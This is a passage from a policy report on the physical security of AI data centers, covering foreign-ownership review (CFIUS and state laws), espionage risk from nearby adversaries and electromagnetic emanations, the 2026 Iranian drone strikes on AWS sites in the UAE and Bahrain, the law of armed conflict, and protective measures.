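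Morrison Foerster's *President Biden Orders Cryptocurrency Miner to Divest Property Near Missile Base* concludes that the government worried about the equipment as much as the ownership. But it also notes that CleanSpark planned to install foreign-made mining machines of its own. If CleanSpark did so, the deciding factor was probably not the machines alone but who controlled them so close to the base.

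### Protection from the neighbors

The real estate rules protected a missile base from a data facility. They would not have protected the nearby Microsoft data center if the base had not been there. Microsoft reportedly raised the concern, but Biden's order does not mention the company. Morrison Foerster points out that if the plot had been a mile farther from the base, CFIUS would probably have had no power to review the purchase. The same facility could then still have operated near Microsoft's data center.

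No federal rule gives a privately owned AI data center its own protected zone. Part 802 covers ports, listed military installations and other listed US government property. CFIUS could add more government property to the list, so a data center on federal land might qualify, and the Trump administration has directed that AI data centers at Energy Department sites be designated "critical defense facilities." A company's own campus would not qualify this way, even if it were used to train an important model, because it is not government property.

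CFIUS reviews can still protect a private site incidentally. If the site is near a listed base, CFIUS can review many foreign purchases of land around it. CFIUS can also review a foreign takeover of an existing business next door, wherever the site is in the country, and it includes proximity among the eight kinds of risk it most often finds. The main gap is empty land or an empty building far from any listed site, where a foreign company can start a new operation without acquiring a US business.

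In 2022, Treasury decided that CFIUS had no authority over a Chinese company's purchase of land near an Air Force base in North Dakota. Treasury has since added bases to the list of sites near which CFIUS can review land purchases. An AI developer cannot count on Treasury adding its data centers, and a new listing would not undo purchases already made.

State laws fill little of the gap. Florida restricts land purchases by certain foreign parties within 10 miles of military bases and critical infrastructure, but its list of critical infrastructure includes facilities such as power plants, ports and telephone switching offices, not data centers. The Data Infrastructure Risk Reduction Act, introduced in Congress in May 2026, would have the US cybersecurity agency identify which data centers count as critical infrastructure and plan their defense. The bill would not create a protected zone around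 those data centers, but it could become the basis for one.

A developer can protect itself better by contract. CoStar News' *Wyoming Data Center Site Up for Grabs* reports that the local development group that sold MineOne its plot kept a right of first refusal, the first chance to buy if the owner resold. A developer moving into a business park could ask for the same right over adjoining plots, or for a say in their first sale. These terms are much easier to get before the developer has committed to the park.

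The order also came almost two years after MineOne's purchase. An AI developer with a suspicious neighbor would have to protect its model weights throughout a similar delay, even if the government eventually agreed that the neighbor was a risk.

### State laws and the courts

At least 28 states restrict foreign ownership of land or critical infrastructure. Since July 1, 2026, Florida's newest law, SB 484, has barred public electric utilities from knowingly serving large facilities that a "foreign entity of concern" owns or controls. The term covers companies organized or based in a listed country, as well as entities that such a country's government controls. The law presumes that anyone with at least 25% of an entity's votes or profits controls it.

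The threshold gives utilities a simple test, but investors can arrange their holdings to avoid it. A Chinese state company entitled to 24% of the profits would avoid the presumption, even if a contract gave it as much say as before. A company like MineOne, which was registered in the British Virgin Islands and owned by individuals, might fall outside the definition altogether, depending on where it had its main office.

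Arkansas bars "prohibited foreign parties" from owning any part of a cryptocurrency mine and from controlling a data center. A Texas bill, SB 2117, would create a state version of CFIUS to review attempts by foreign parties to take control of Texas businesses, real estate or critical infrastructure. It would apply to parties from countries without a US trade agreement. ArentFox Schiff describes the bill as under consideration, but the Texas legislature's next regular session begins in January 2027.

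Opponents of state restrictions argue that national security is a federal matter and that CFIUS leaves no room for state versions of its review. In *Shen v. Commissioner*, Chinese citizens living in Florida challenged the state's 2023 land law. A federal appeals court sided with two of them in a preliminary ruling in February 2024, but a later panel upheld the law's registration and affidavit requirements 2–1. ArentFox Schiff read the decision as confirming that states can add ownership restrictions to federal review. That reading may be too broad, because a duty to register is much milder than a ban.

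In *GH American Energy v. Vegas*, a federal trial court in Texas upheld the state's critical infrastructure law, reasoning that CFIUS has no jurisdiction over activities within a single state. An appeals court might not accept that reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with MineOne, where the president forced the sale of 12 acres in Wyoming.

### An example deal

Suppose a fund registered in Singapore buys 300 acres of rural land in northern Florida, 60 miles from Moody Air Force Base in Georgia. It builds a 300-megawatt data center there and rents it to a US operating company. The fund also takes a 20% stake in that company and an observer seat on its board. A Chinese state-owned company is entitled to 30% of the fund's profits. A US developer will train its models in the data center.

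| Test | Likely result | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Real estate review | Reviewable, because Moody is on the 100-mile list; filing is voluntary | A plot more than 100 miles from Moody and outside every other listed zone |
| Control of a US business | Not reviewable on this ground, because the fund cannot make the operator's decisions | The power to choose the operator's chief executive |
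| Non-controlling investment | Reviewable only if the operator is a TID US business | An operator that develops export-controlled AI systems |
| Mandatory filing | Not required, because the Chinese government's indirect stake in the operator is too small | An operator whose technology would need a license for export to the fund |
| Florida SB 484 | Utility service prohibited, because the 30% profit share creates a presumption of Chinese state control over the building's owner | A profit share below 25% and no other sign of control |
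| Arkansas SB 79, if the site were there | Prohibited if the fund counts as a prohibited foreign party | Selling control of the data center to a US owner |
| Texas SB 2117, if it passed and the site were there | Possibly no review, because Singapore has a US trade agreement | A fund from a country without one |

Florida's 2023 land law might also block the purchase. CFIUS could let the fund keep its investment on the condition that US citizens run the building and CFIUS approves the contractors. Florida's SB 484 would still deny the site utility power, so the fund would have to reduce the Chinese share or sell the data center.

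Before buying, the fund and the developer should map every listed site and trace where each investor's money comes from. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) advises developers to do both during planning, document the analysis, and schedule time for a review.

### Objections to ownership controls

Critics say there is little public evidence of harm. In the MineOne case, Microsoft said it had "no direct indications of malicious activities," and reporters found no direct links between the owners and the Chinese government. Biden's order describes what MineOne might do and what its equipment might be capable of, but does not allege that anyone spied. The bitcoin investor Nic Carter suggested that competing data-center companies were behind the concern, according to Fortune (2024).

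Defenders can reply that the law is preventive. The president needs credible evidence that a foreign owner might threaten national security, not proof that it already has, and some of that evidence may be secret. This standard is reasonable next to a nuclear missile base, where a single mistake could do extreme harm, but outsiders cannot check whether officials applied it well. The case shows that the government took the risk seriously, but it provides little evidence of how often foreign owners spy.

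Critics also object that these laws discriminate by nationality. The American Civil Liberties Union joined the challenge to Florida's land law, which restricts purchases by individuals as well as companies. Supporters point to the duty under Chinese law to assist intelligence work, which could put even an unwilling owner under pressure. That argument better supports examining who controls a large data center than restricting where an immigrant can buy a home. Federal reviews are less open to the charge of discrimination because officials judge each deal separately, although Chinese buyers still face much closer scrutiny.

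Ownership controls can also deprive AI projects of capital. Gigawatt-scale sites cost tens of billions of dollars, and foreign investors are an obvious source of money on that scale. In 2025, investors from the United Arab Emirates filed 18 notices and investors from Japan filed 23, for deals of all kinds. Only 13% of all notices that year ended in conditions, abandonment or a presidential block. This suggests that the main effect on most investors who file is delay, but the figure excludes investors who never proposed a deal because they expected trouble.

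The Trump administration is trying to reduce delays for investors it trusts. Under a proposed Known Investor Program, frequent filers would give CFIUS detailed information about themselves before they have a particular deal for it to review. CFIUS began a pilot in May 2025 and asked for public comments in February 2026. The proposed criteria concern the investor's history with CFIUS and its ties to sanctioned parties or adversary countries. They do not formally limit the program to investors from certain countries, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026).

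The Treasury had not finished designing the program by September 2026, and Kirkland & Ellis questions whether it will save time or just move the work earlier. Early vetting could establish who is behind a fund, but CFIUS would still need to read the terms of each deal to determine whether a lease lets the fund's contractors into the server halls.

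## Adversary intelligence presence near a site

Adversary presence means people, premises or equipment close to a site that a hostile intelligence service can use. The service doesn't need to own anything nearby to spy on a data center. It can pay a cleaner or a technician who regularly walks past the servers, rent an office across the street, or leave equipment in a neighbor's building. Foreign ownership of land doesn't necessarily mean presence, since the owner may be a pension fund that never sends anyone there.

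The definition concerns the opportunity to spy, so finding a presence does not prove that anyone is spying. ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, takes the same approach to planning rooms for classified work. It tells planners to identify the other occupants of the building and of adjacent ones, and says they may need extra countermeasures in areas where certain high-threat countries have diplomats. The government keeps its country threat ratings classified, so an AI developer can follow the same procedure but cannot look up how the government rates each country.

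AI data centers have no official guidance of this kind yet. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, covers only the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, the building and the staff to a related project.

### Which kinds of spying depend on nearness

| Kind of collection | Does nearness help? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Emanations | Yes, a great deal | The signals are weak and fade quickly |
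| Radio interception | Usually | Most devices on a site transmit over short ranges |
| Watching deliveries and staff | Yes, for detail | Someone at the gate can recognize people and suppliers |
| Recruiting employees | Sometimes | Meeting people is easier nearby, but pressure can come from anywhere |
| Access through a shared building | Entirely | The spy has to be inside |
| Remote hacking | No | The attacker comes in over a network |
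| Satellite imagery | No | The camera is overhead wherever the site stands |

A person who lives or works near a site can add to what satellite pictures and permit files reveal by noting the names on the trucks, the times when shifts change and the faces of the people who come in every morning. An adversary may later try to recruit some of those people.

Recruitment can happen at any distance, so half a mile of empty land around the data center would not prevent it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, describes how Chinese authorities pressure people abroad by threatening their relatives' careers or health care in China.

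A spy near the site could more realistically use emanations to steal the encryption key that protects a model than to steal the model itself. Frontier model weights run to terabytes, according to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think tank study that drew on 21 experts. If a leak carried 1,000 bits per second, one terabyte would take about 250 years to escape, while a 256-bit key would take about a quarter of a second. Real leaks are noisier and less regular, but the gap is large enough that the key is still the more realistic target. The thief would also need the encrypted files, perhaps from remote hackers who had already copied them over the network.

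### Distance and shielding

Engineers at Bell Labs discovered during World War II that their encryption machines gave off electromagnetic signals that revealed message patterns. SAME's *Creating SCIFs That Secure and Inspire*, from a society of US military engineers, lists distance, radio shielding, and filters on power and data lines as the countermeasures. The US government calls this field TEMPEST.

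Distance helps because a radio signal spreads out as it travels. In free space, the power that reaches a receiver is proportional to 1/d², where d is its distance from the source. Moving the receiver from 100 meters to 1 kilometer therefore reduces the power by a factor of 100. This is a reduction of 20 decibels (dB), since every 10 dB is a factor of ten.

Shielding can do far more. NAVFAC's *TEMPEST Radio Frequency Interference (RFI) Shielded Enclosure* (2026), a US military construction specification, describes demountable enclosures that provide 50 dB of shielding, which it treats as a lower level of protection. In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* says a full six-sided enclosure built to NSA 94-106, an older National Security Agency specification, can reach 100 dB.

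| Measure | Decibels | Signal power falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver moves from 100 meters to 1 kilometer | 20 | 100 |
| Receiver moves from 100 meters to 10 kilometers | 40 | 10,000 |
| Demountable shielded enclosure | 50 | 100,000 |
| Full six-sided enclosure | Up to 100 | Up to 10 billion |

Moving a receiver from 100 meters to about 32 kilometers away would weaken the signal as much as the weaker enclosure does. No developer will buy that much land. But the reductions from distance and shielding add in decibels, so a site with 1 kilometer of clear ground and a 50 dB enclosure has 70 dB more protection than an unshielded site with a listener at 100 meters.

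The square law gives only a first estimate, because walls and hills weaken a signal further, while power cables and metal pipes can carry it farther than open air would. Thousands of machines running at once may also mask each other's signals. IAPS notes that chipmakers keep their designs private, which makes it hard for independent researchers to learn how much signal AI hardware leaks.

US rules for classified rooms combine distance and shielding. Under ODNI's specifications, a technical specialist orders shielding if signals have not faded enough at the edge of the "inspectable space," roughly the area around the room that the owner can search and control. A wide plot can reduce the need for shielding. According to *In Compliance Magazine*, the ordinary construction method often takes advantage of this distance, because it puts foil between two layers of drywall and the screws pierce the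 foil.

The draft SL5 standard (Thiergart et al.) is stricter. It requires radio shielding, dedicated power conditioning and wired equipment in every "Red Zone," an area where equipment can reach protected information, no matter how far away the nearest neighbor is. It also calls for racks shielded to the NSA specification around the systems that process the most sensitive models. The draft does not yet specify how much attenuation the racks must provide or how to classify Red Zones for TEMPEST purposes. Such classifications often depend partly on how close an attacker could get, so a later version might relax some requirements for remote sites.

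Shielding an AI data center will be harder than shielding a conference room. Every door, cable and pipe makes a hole in the enclosure that needs its own treatment, and AI racks need thick power cables and a constant flow of coolant. NAVFAC's specification covers only enclosures smaller than about 50 square meters and tells designers of larger ones to consult NAVFAC's engineers first. Harris and Harris think developers could not retrofit existing buildings to meet TEMPEST standards.

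### Documented cases and inference

Jeremie and Edouard Harris spent a year on the Gladstone report, published in April 2025. They interviewed over 100 specialists, including former intelligence officers and AI researchers, and toured a data center with former special forces operators in November 2024. They conclude that the Chinese government has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier AI company in the United States. They also allege covert Chinese funding of lawsuits against data centers.

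Readers can check very little of this. Most of the sources are anonymous, and Gladstone blacked out many passages and randomized the length of the gaps. Gladstone also advises the US government on AI security, so it has a professional interest in the subject. This doesn't make the claims false, and former intelligence officers are the people most likely to know, but their confidence can't replace evidence.

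In their section on emanations, Harris and Harris acknowledge the usual view that these signals carry too little data to reveal a model's weights. They call it "plausible" that some hostile states can extract weights directly under certain conditions, but the passage that explains why is redacted. The one example they could share was a live demonstration in which hackers used a small AI model's hardware power consumption to work out its architecture, which is the model's layout without the trained numbers that make it useful. The demonstration is good evidence that AI hardware leaks information, but it falls far short of showing that someone outside the building could copy a frontier model.

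Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* also relays secondhand accounts of two real incidents. In one, someone attacked a top US technology company's AI data center and stole intellectual property. In the other, an attack on a component would have shut a similar data center for months if it had succeeded. The public account gives no company, date or method for either, so it is unclear whether the attackers needed to be nearby.

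A former OpenAI researcher described to Harris and Harris two security flaws at the company that together would have let someone copy the weights of its most valuable model undetected. The researcher said the flaws went unfixed for months. OpenAI told Perrigo that the claims "appear outdated." The flaws were in software and networks, so moving the data center would not have fixed them.

IAPS is more restrained, judging that today's AI hardware is "likely poorly defended" against attacks that measure electromagnetic or power signals, and that data centers outside the West will be especially vulnerable. These are expert judgments about weakness rather than findings about actual attacks.

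In colocation, several companies rent space in one data center and share its power, cooling and network connections. Shah and Feldman (2026) warn in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that an American company could be training its best model one rack away from a Chinese tenant. A tenant or technician with regular access could plant surveillance equipment or replace a component with an altered one. They think the danger is growing in Southeast Asia, where American and Chinese companies are competing for scarce space and landlords rarely disclose who their other tenants are.

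Shah and Feldman make a convincing case that the opportunity exists, but they cite no example of a tenant stealing from a neighbor this way, and their main precedent, the MineOne case, isn't one. They report that colocation makes up over 90% of public data centers but only about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. The largest AI clusters often fill whole buildings, so a rival tenant is more likely to be a problem for smaller sites that serve models than for a gigawatt training campus.

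A January 2025 U.S. rule would have required companies to keep model weights on separate servers from other companies' data, but it is now effectively dead. Separate servers would have helped prevent digital snooping between tenants, but would have done less to prevent physical tampering by people with a reason to be in the server room.

The better-documented thefts did not require spies near the site. Harris and Harris cite a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets for Chinese firms, and Chinese state-backed hackers who obtained a Microsoft key that gave access to customers' cloud data. The engineer already had access through his job, and the hackers worked remotely. The public record misses most state operations, so it can't be used to estimate how common spying from nearby is.

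### Three locations

If a remote campus's data halls stand 1 kilometer from the nearest public road and the developer owns all the land between, the site has good protection against listening and watching, but much less against recruitment. A van parked on the road would be conspicuous, and guards could question anyone who came closer. Strangers would also stand out in the nearest town, except during construction, when an intelligence officer could easily blend in with the other newcomers. Once the site is running, much of the staff may live in that town and use the same few bars and gyms, which makes them easy to identify.

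A smaller data center downtown might be 40 meters from a hostile state's consulate, with a Chinese cloud company renting the floor below. A signal would be about 600 times (28 dB) stronger at the consulate than at 1 kilometer, but a 50 dB enclosure would more than make up for the difference. Watching the site is harder to prevent, because someone who sits in a café opposite the entrance every day attracts no attention in a city. Police generally cannot enter a consulate's offices without permission, so they could not remove suspicious equipment even if they knew where it was.

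The tenant downstairs is probably the more serious problem, because it has a legal duty to assist Chinese intelligence and its technicians have an ordinary reason to be in the building. The developer could rent the whole building, or at least insist on separate plant rooms, its own maintenance crews and advance notice of new tenants. If the landlord refuses, the developer should keep its most sensitive models elsewhere.

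The third location is a developer's office in San Francisco, hundreds of miles from its data center. If engineers there can copy the weights from their desks, a spy has no reason to go near the data center. The SL5 draft deals with this by confining the most sensitive weights to weight enclaves. Offices may connect to the less sensitive part of the secure network, but only from Red Zones, which allow no wireless devices and have no windows except where safety codes require them.

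Even an office with no access to weights has secrets worth stealing. IAPS observes that people can memorize ideas and pass them on in conversation, which they can't do with a model's weights. Researchers told Harris and Harris that a single algorithmic insight could make training ten times more efficient and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. Being nearby helps a spy a great deal, because they only have to overhear the right conversation. A shielded room protects what people say inside it, but staff may also discuss their work elsewhere, such as at lunch.

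Harris and Harris recommend moving this research to new buildings far from cities, where eavesdroppers would find it harder to hide. They admit that some researchers would refuse to leave San Francisco, but suspect that many of the best would go. That seems optimistic if a company's competitors are still hiring there. It may be more practical to keep the office in the city and restrict the most sensitive work to a few protected rooms, although researchers could still be overheard if they discussed that work elsewhere, such as at lunch.

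### If the network is already open

A skeptic could accept all of this and still think that developers should ignore the risk of spies near their sites for now. Spies prefer the route that works with the least effort and risk. Hacking from abroad puts no officer at risk of arrest, can continue unnoticed for months or years, and can be tried against every AI company at once. As long as it works, a spy near the site adds little, and a developer that pays for a remote site and shielded racks is still exposed to hacking. The public record supports the skeptic, since the known thefts came through networks and employees.

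The usual reply is that as network security improves, spies who can no longer get in from abroad will have to rely more on insiders, tampered equipment and collection at close range. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 sites for running finished models, with few outside connections, one-way data links and tight limits on physical access. RAND believes developers could build them with proven technology.

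This reply depends on developers closing their networks, and most have strong commercial reasons not to. RAND concedes that fixed software and limited connectivity make its design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A site that serves millions of customers over the internet will remain open to remote attack, so the skeptic's argument still applies there.

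If a site may one day hold a model in isolation, it makes sense to consider the neighbors before choosing it, because the developer can replace a weak network within a few years, but a consulate across the street will still be there. Checking who occupies the surrounding buildings before signing a lease costs little. Paying much more for a remote plot is harder to justify unless the developer has a credible plan to isolate the network.

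## Exposure to armed attack

A site is exposed to armed attack if someone has both a reason to attack it and suitable weapons that can reach it. The reason may be what the site does, who owns it or which country it is in, so two neighboring data centers can be equally easy to hit and still face different risks.

Political instability is a separate problem from exposure to armed attack. A country whose governments fall every year may have no enemy that wants to bomb its data centers. A developer who checked only for coups, riots and corruption would have missed the danger in the United Arab Emirates at the start of 2026. The country had a reputation for safety and stability, but it hosted American forces and lay a short drone flight from Iran.

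### The March 2026 strikes

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, which retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and several Gulf states. The next day, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the UAE. A drone strike near a third AWS site, in Bahrain, damaged it too.

AWS first reported only that "objects" had hit a data center at 4:30 a.m. Pacific (4:30 p.m. in the UAE), causing sparks and fire, according to the notice reproduced in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Firefighters shut off the building's power and generators. AWS later confirmed that the objects were drones and reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from fighting the fires. In one building, the water was more than an inch deep and over a dozen server racks failed, according to CRN's *Drone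 Strikes Hit AWS Data Centers 'Due To' Middle East Conflict*. CRN attributes the second building's small fire to an indirect impact, although AWS publicly said both buildings were hit directly.

AWS divides each region into at least three availability zones, groups of data centers that it designs to fail independently. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE and impaired one in Bahrain, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. About 60 AWS services failed, including basic computing and storage, and people across the region lost access to banking, payment and delivery apps.

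On March 2, AWS expected recovery to take "at least a day." Iran struck again in Bahrain in early April, and the country's interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company facility, according to UNN's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain*. The whole Bahrain region went offline that month after losing a second zone. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) reported that at the end of April neither region could support customers' applications and AWS had suspended billing.

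AWS has permanently lost all data that customers kept only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the three UAE zones, according to two notices it posted on September 15. These notices, quoted by Markovic (2026) in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, are the latest detailed account of the recovery. AWS is still working on the other two UAE zones and has given no reopening date. It promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups or data they could still copy.

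### What Iran wanted

Iran's Fars News Agency said the attack on the Amazon data center in Bahrain was meant to find out how such sites were helping enemy armed forces and intelligence services (Kahn, 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). Bombing a building seems unlikely to reveal what its servers were doing. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, has also given a simpler reason, that Amazon supports the US military.

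The British defense think tank RUSI considers it "highly likely" that Iran hit the UAE sites deliberately. In RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, Jarnecki and Sylvia note that Iran's other strikes in the Gulf were fairly precise and that a data center is a large target. They suggest three motives: to scare off investors and impose costs on American companies, to disrupt or learn about military computing, and to make ordinary people feel the war's effects. They doubt that Iran knew whether the sites handled any military work.

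The cause of the damage in Bahrain is less clear. AWS described a drone strike near its building, RUSI attributes the damage to debris from a nearby strike, and Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* attributes it to debris from a downed drone. Iran may have aimed at the data center and missed, or aimed at something else. Its intentions in the later attacks are clearer. On July 21 the IRGC said its cruise missiles had "destroyed" Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain in reply to a US strike on an unfinished Iranian nuclear plant (Kamiar, 2026, *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*). Three days later it said it had destroyed the remaining buildings (Sputnik, 2026, *伊朗伊斯兰革命卫队声称已摧毁亚马逊在巴林数据中心的残余建筑*), so the first claim was probably exaggerated. AWS's public dashboard did not confirm the July 21 strike.

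Iran has also threatened sites built specifically for AI. In April an IRGC officer promised the "complete and utter annihilation" of Stargate UAE, OpenAI's planned $30 billion campus in Abu Dhabi, if the United States attacked Iranian civilian infrastructure, according to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI's $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). Iran did not carry out that threat. The Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, reports that Iran also named 18 technology companies as military targets and that an attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai. Dubai's media office first dismissed the Oracle report as "fake news," then confirmed a day later that authorities had responded to an incident, according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE*.

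### Why the zones failed together

AWS keeps the zones of a region within 100 kilometers of each other, according to *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026). At that distance, a signal can travel through fiber and back in about a millisecond, so the zones can keep matching copies of data. The zones are also far enough apart that a fire, a burst pipe or a failed substation will rarely affect two at once.

If each of three zones has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious accident on any given day, and the accidents are independent, at least two zones will fail on the same day about three times in a million days, or once in 900 years. Failures in a war are not independent, because one commander can order strikes on several zones in the same afternoon. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which a single event disables systems that should back each other up. The extra 100 kilometers gave little protection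 against drones that had already crossed the Gulf.

Copies in another region would have survived, and on March 2 AWS advised customers to restore their systems from remote backups, "ideally in Europe." A developer could protect its model weights the same way, though each copy would give thieves another place to steal them from. But it could not move its chips out of the war zone in time. RUSI adds that the strikes weaken the case for laws requiring a country's data to be stored domestically, since those laws can also keep the backups within range of attack.

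### When a data center is a lawful target

The law of armed conflict divides objects into civilian objects, which nobody may attack, and military objectives. Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets two conditions for a military objective:

1. By its nature, location, purpose or use, the object makes an effective contribution to military action.
2. Destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

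Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the protocol, but the same definition binds them as customary law, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. For most data centers, the important words in the definition are "use," meaning what armed forces do there now, and "purpose," meaning what they will do there later. Under the prevailing view, an attacker in doubt must treat the building as civilian.

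Suppose a developer trains a model in Texas and an army runs it on servers in Germany during a war. The German site is a military objective if the model helps with operations and losing the site would hurt the army. On Just Security's reading, the Texas site does not become one merely because it trained the model before the war, but it could if it is still updating the army's version.

In the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), West Point law professors Alcala and Nasu take a broader view of which sites may be attacked. They argue that a contract for military use can be enough to show an enemy's intent, even if its forces have not yet used the equipment. On Just Security's view, what matters is the service a building provides, not its owner's contracts. Alcala and Nasu add that computers with exceptional processing power may qualify as targets because an army could turn to them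 as a reserve. A frontier AI data center fits that description better than almost any other building, so on this view it could lose its protection early in a war. The two professors warn, however, against presuming that any such site is a target.

Lawyers also disagree about how backups affect the attacker's advantage. Alcala and Nasu think that destroying one server may bring no definite advantage if the same information exists elsewhere. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), holds that the advantage must be judged without regard to backups. Just Security argues that the building remains a target, but that backups reduce the advantage of attacking it and therefore the harm to civilians that an attack can justify.

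Civilian harm is the main issue when military and commercial customers share a building. Under the dominant view, military use of part of the building makes all of it a military objective. The United States and Israel give no separate weight to the civilian servers inside. The International Committee of the Red Cross does count damage to those servers, and considers an attack unlawful if the expected civilian damage would be excessive compared with the military gain. Under either view, the attacker must consider foreseeable injuries and deaths outside the building, such as those caused by a hospital losing a critical system, but not inconvenience, such as a banking app outage.

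Governments must also take feasible steps to protect their own civilians. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) concludes that governments should put military and civilian computing in separate data centers. Lawfare notes that separating customers by software is not enough, because their data may still sit on the same physical machines. South Korea runs a dedicated defense data center, and Amazon sells the Pentagon self-contained modules that can be kept separate from its commercial sites.

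Moffet and Travers call the March strikes likely war crimes. Just Security is more cautious. It found no public evidence that any military used the three sites, and notes that US rules generally keep Pentagon data in the United States or on American bases. The strikes were unlawful if the sites were purely civilian, which outsiders cannot establish. Iran could not easily have established it either, because cloud companies don't publish where each customer's work runs. According to SMEX, a digital rights group, the United States and Israel bombed at least two data centers in Tehran within days, one of them reportedly linked to the IRGC.

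A developer should therefore not rely on civilian status for protection. Keeping military work in a separate building still makes sense, since it removes the best legal argument for attacking the commercial building and may influence an attacker that cares about its reputation. This separation would not have stopped Iran, which openly threatened companies in the region for having American shareholders.

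### Protection against weapons

| Measure | What it helps against | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the adversary | Rockets, artillery and short-range drones | Long-range missiles; attackers already in the country | Giving up some cheap power or nearby customers |
| Dispersal over several sites | Losing everything in one attack | Each site is as easy to hit as before | Duplicate equipment and guards; harder training |
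| Hardened walls and roofs | Fragments, near misses and small drones | Direct hits by heavy missiles | More expensive construction and slower repairs |
| Underground halls | Most drones and many missiles | Cooling and power equipment at the surface; bombs made to penetrate bunkers | Excavation and a longer wait for the first chips |
| Air defense | Drones and missiles in flight | Large salvos; falling debris | Interceptors and crews, usually with a government's consent |

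Even with these measures, power and cooling are hard to protect. Chillers and cooling towers have to release heat into the open air, gas turbines and diesel generators need air and an exhaust, and power lines cross miles of land that the owner doesn't control. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Kahn, said that an attacker can take a site fully offline by knocking out some of its chillers.

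An underground hall can still be worth building because it protects the chips and other IT hardware that make up most of a site's cost, as well as the stored data. It does less to keep the site running during a war, but a company that loses its chillers but keeps its chips can resume work much sooner than one that loses both. Spare chillers and transformers stored off site would shorten the outage further.

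Air defense covers the outdoor equipment too, but some weapons will get through in a large attack. The Emirati military counted 165 ballistic missiles and more than 540 drones in the opening attacks. If defenders stopped 95% of 540 drones, 27 would still arrive. Interceptors often cost far more than the drones they destroy, and a government short of interceptors may protect its cities and air bases before data centers.

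UAE officials were revising the design of the country's 5-gigawatt AI project, which includes Stargate, because of the war, six people told Reuters (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller, hardened sites would replace a single ten-square-mile campus. Underground construction is also under consideration, according to *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026). The published reports do not include a cost estimate for these changes. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the capacity but had not signed a lease by mid-September, according to *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* (Tom's Hardware).

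Other companies are still expanding in the Gulf. AWS said in late August that it would open its first Saudi region in December (Asharq Al-Awsat, *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December*, 2026). Oracle is adding data centers in both Saudi Arabia and the UAE but is wary of publishing their locations (Nagraj, *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia*, 2026). Secrecy may delay an attacker a little, but the IRGC's video threatening Stargate included a satellite picture of the construction site.

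### The US interior

A data center in Ohio is far beyond the range of drones launched from Iran. The Modern War Institute thinks that sites inside the United States and China have some protection from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks. Russia and China have missiles that could reach Ohio, but using them would risk nuclear war. The institute nevertheless expects defense planners to worry more as the economy comes to depend on a few dozen very large campuses.

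Distance from an adversary does not protect a data center if the adversary can launch weapons from nearby. In June 2025 Ukraine launched small drones from trucks it had smuggled deep into Russia, and some hit bombers at an air base in Siberia more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine. A state willing to take a similar risk could use the same method to attack a data center's chillers in Ohio. No state is publicly known to have done this to an American data center.

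The attackers known so far had simpler weapons. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) says that protesters and anti-AI groups have launched homemade explosives at generators and other energy equipment outside data centers, and that intelligence agencies have warned of escalation. It describes these attacks only briefly, so the damage is hard to judge. Operators have no general duty to report break-ins, so their frequency is unknown. The think tank considers Americans more likely than foreign agents to attack a domestic site. It wants $2 billion more spent on cyber and physical defenses by 2030.

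Substations have a longer record of attacks than data centers do. In December 2022 someone shot at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cutting power to about 45,000 customers, some of them for days. In August 2025 a federal judge sentenced the neo-Nazi leader Brandon Russell to 20 years in prison for conspiring to attack substations around Baltimore. Neither case involved a data center, but gunfire could do similar damage to the transformers that supply one.

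The interior is therefore much safer than the Gulf from missiles and military drones, but not from attacks by a few determined people. Guards, fences and cameras, which were useless against the drones in the UAE, help against someone with a rifle or a homemade bomb. A solid wall that hides the transformers from the road also helps, and it costs very little compared with the chips they power.

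## Local labor and the vetting of workers

A developer has to let thousands of workers past the guards to build the site, and the location largely determines who those workers are. Near a big city, the developer can hire many of the electricians and pipefitters it needs locally. In a rural county, most of them have to come from elsewhere, and local contractors will know less about them.

| Campus | Construction workers | Permanent jobs |
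|---|---|---|
| Stargate, Abilene, Texas | Up to 9,000 | About 300 |
| Meta Hyperion, Richland Parish, Louisiana | 7,500 at peak | About 1,000 |
| Meta, El Paso, Texas | More than 4,000 at peak | More than 300 |
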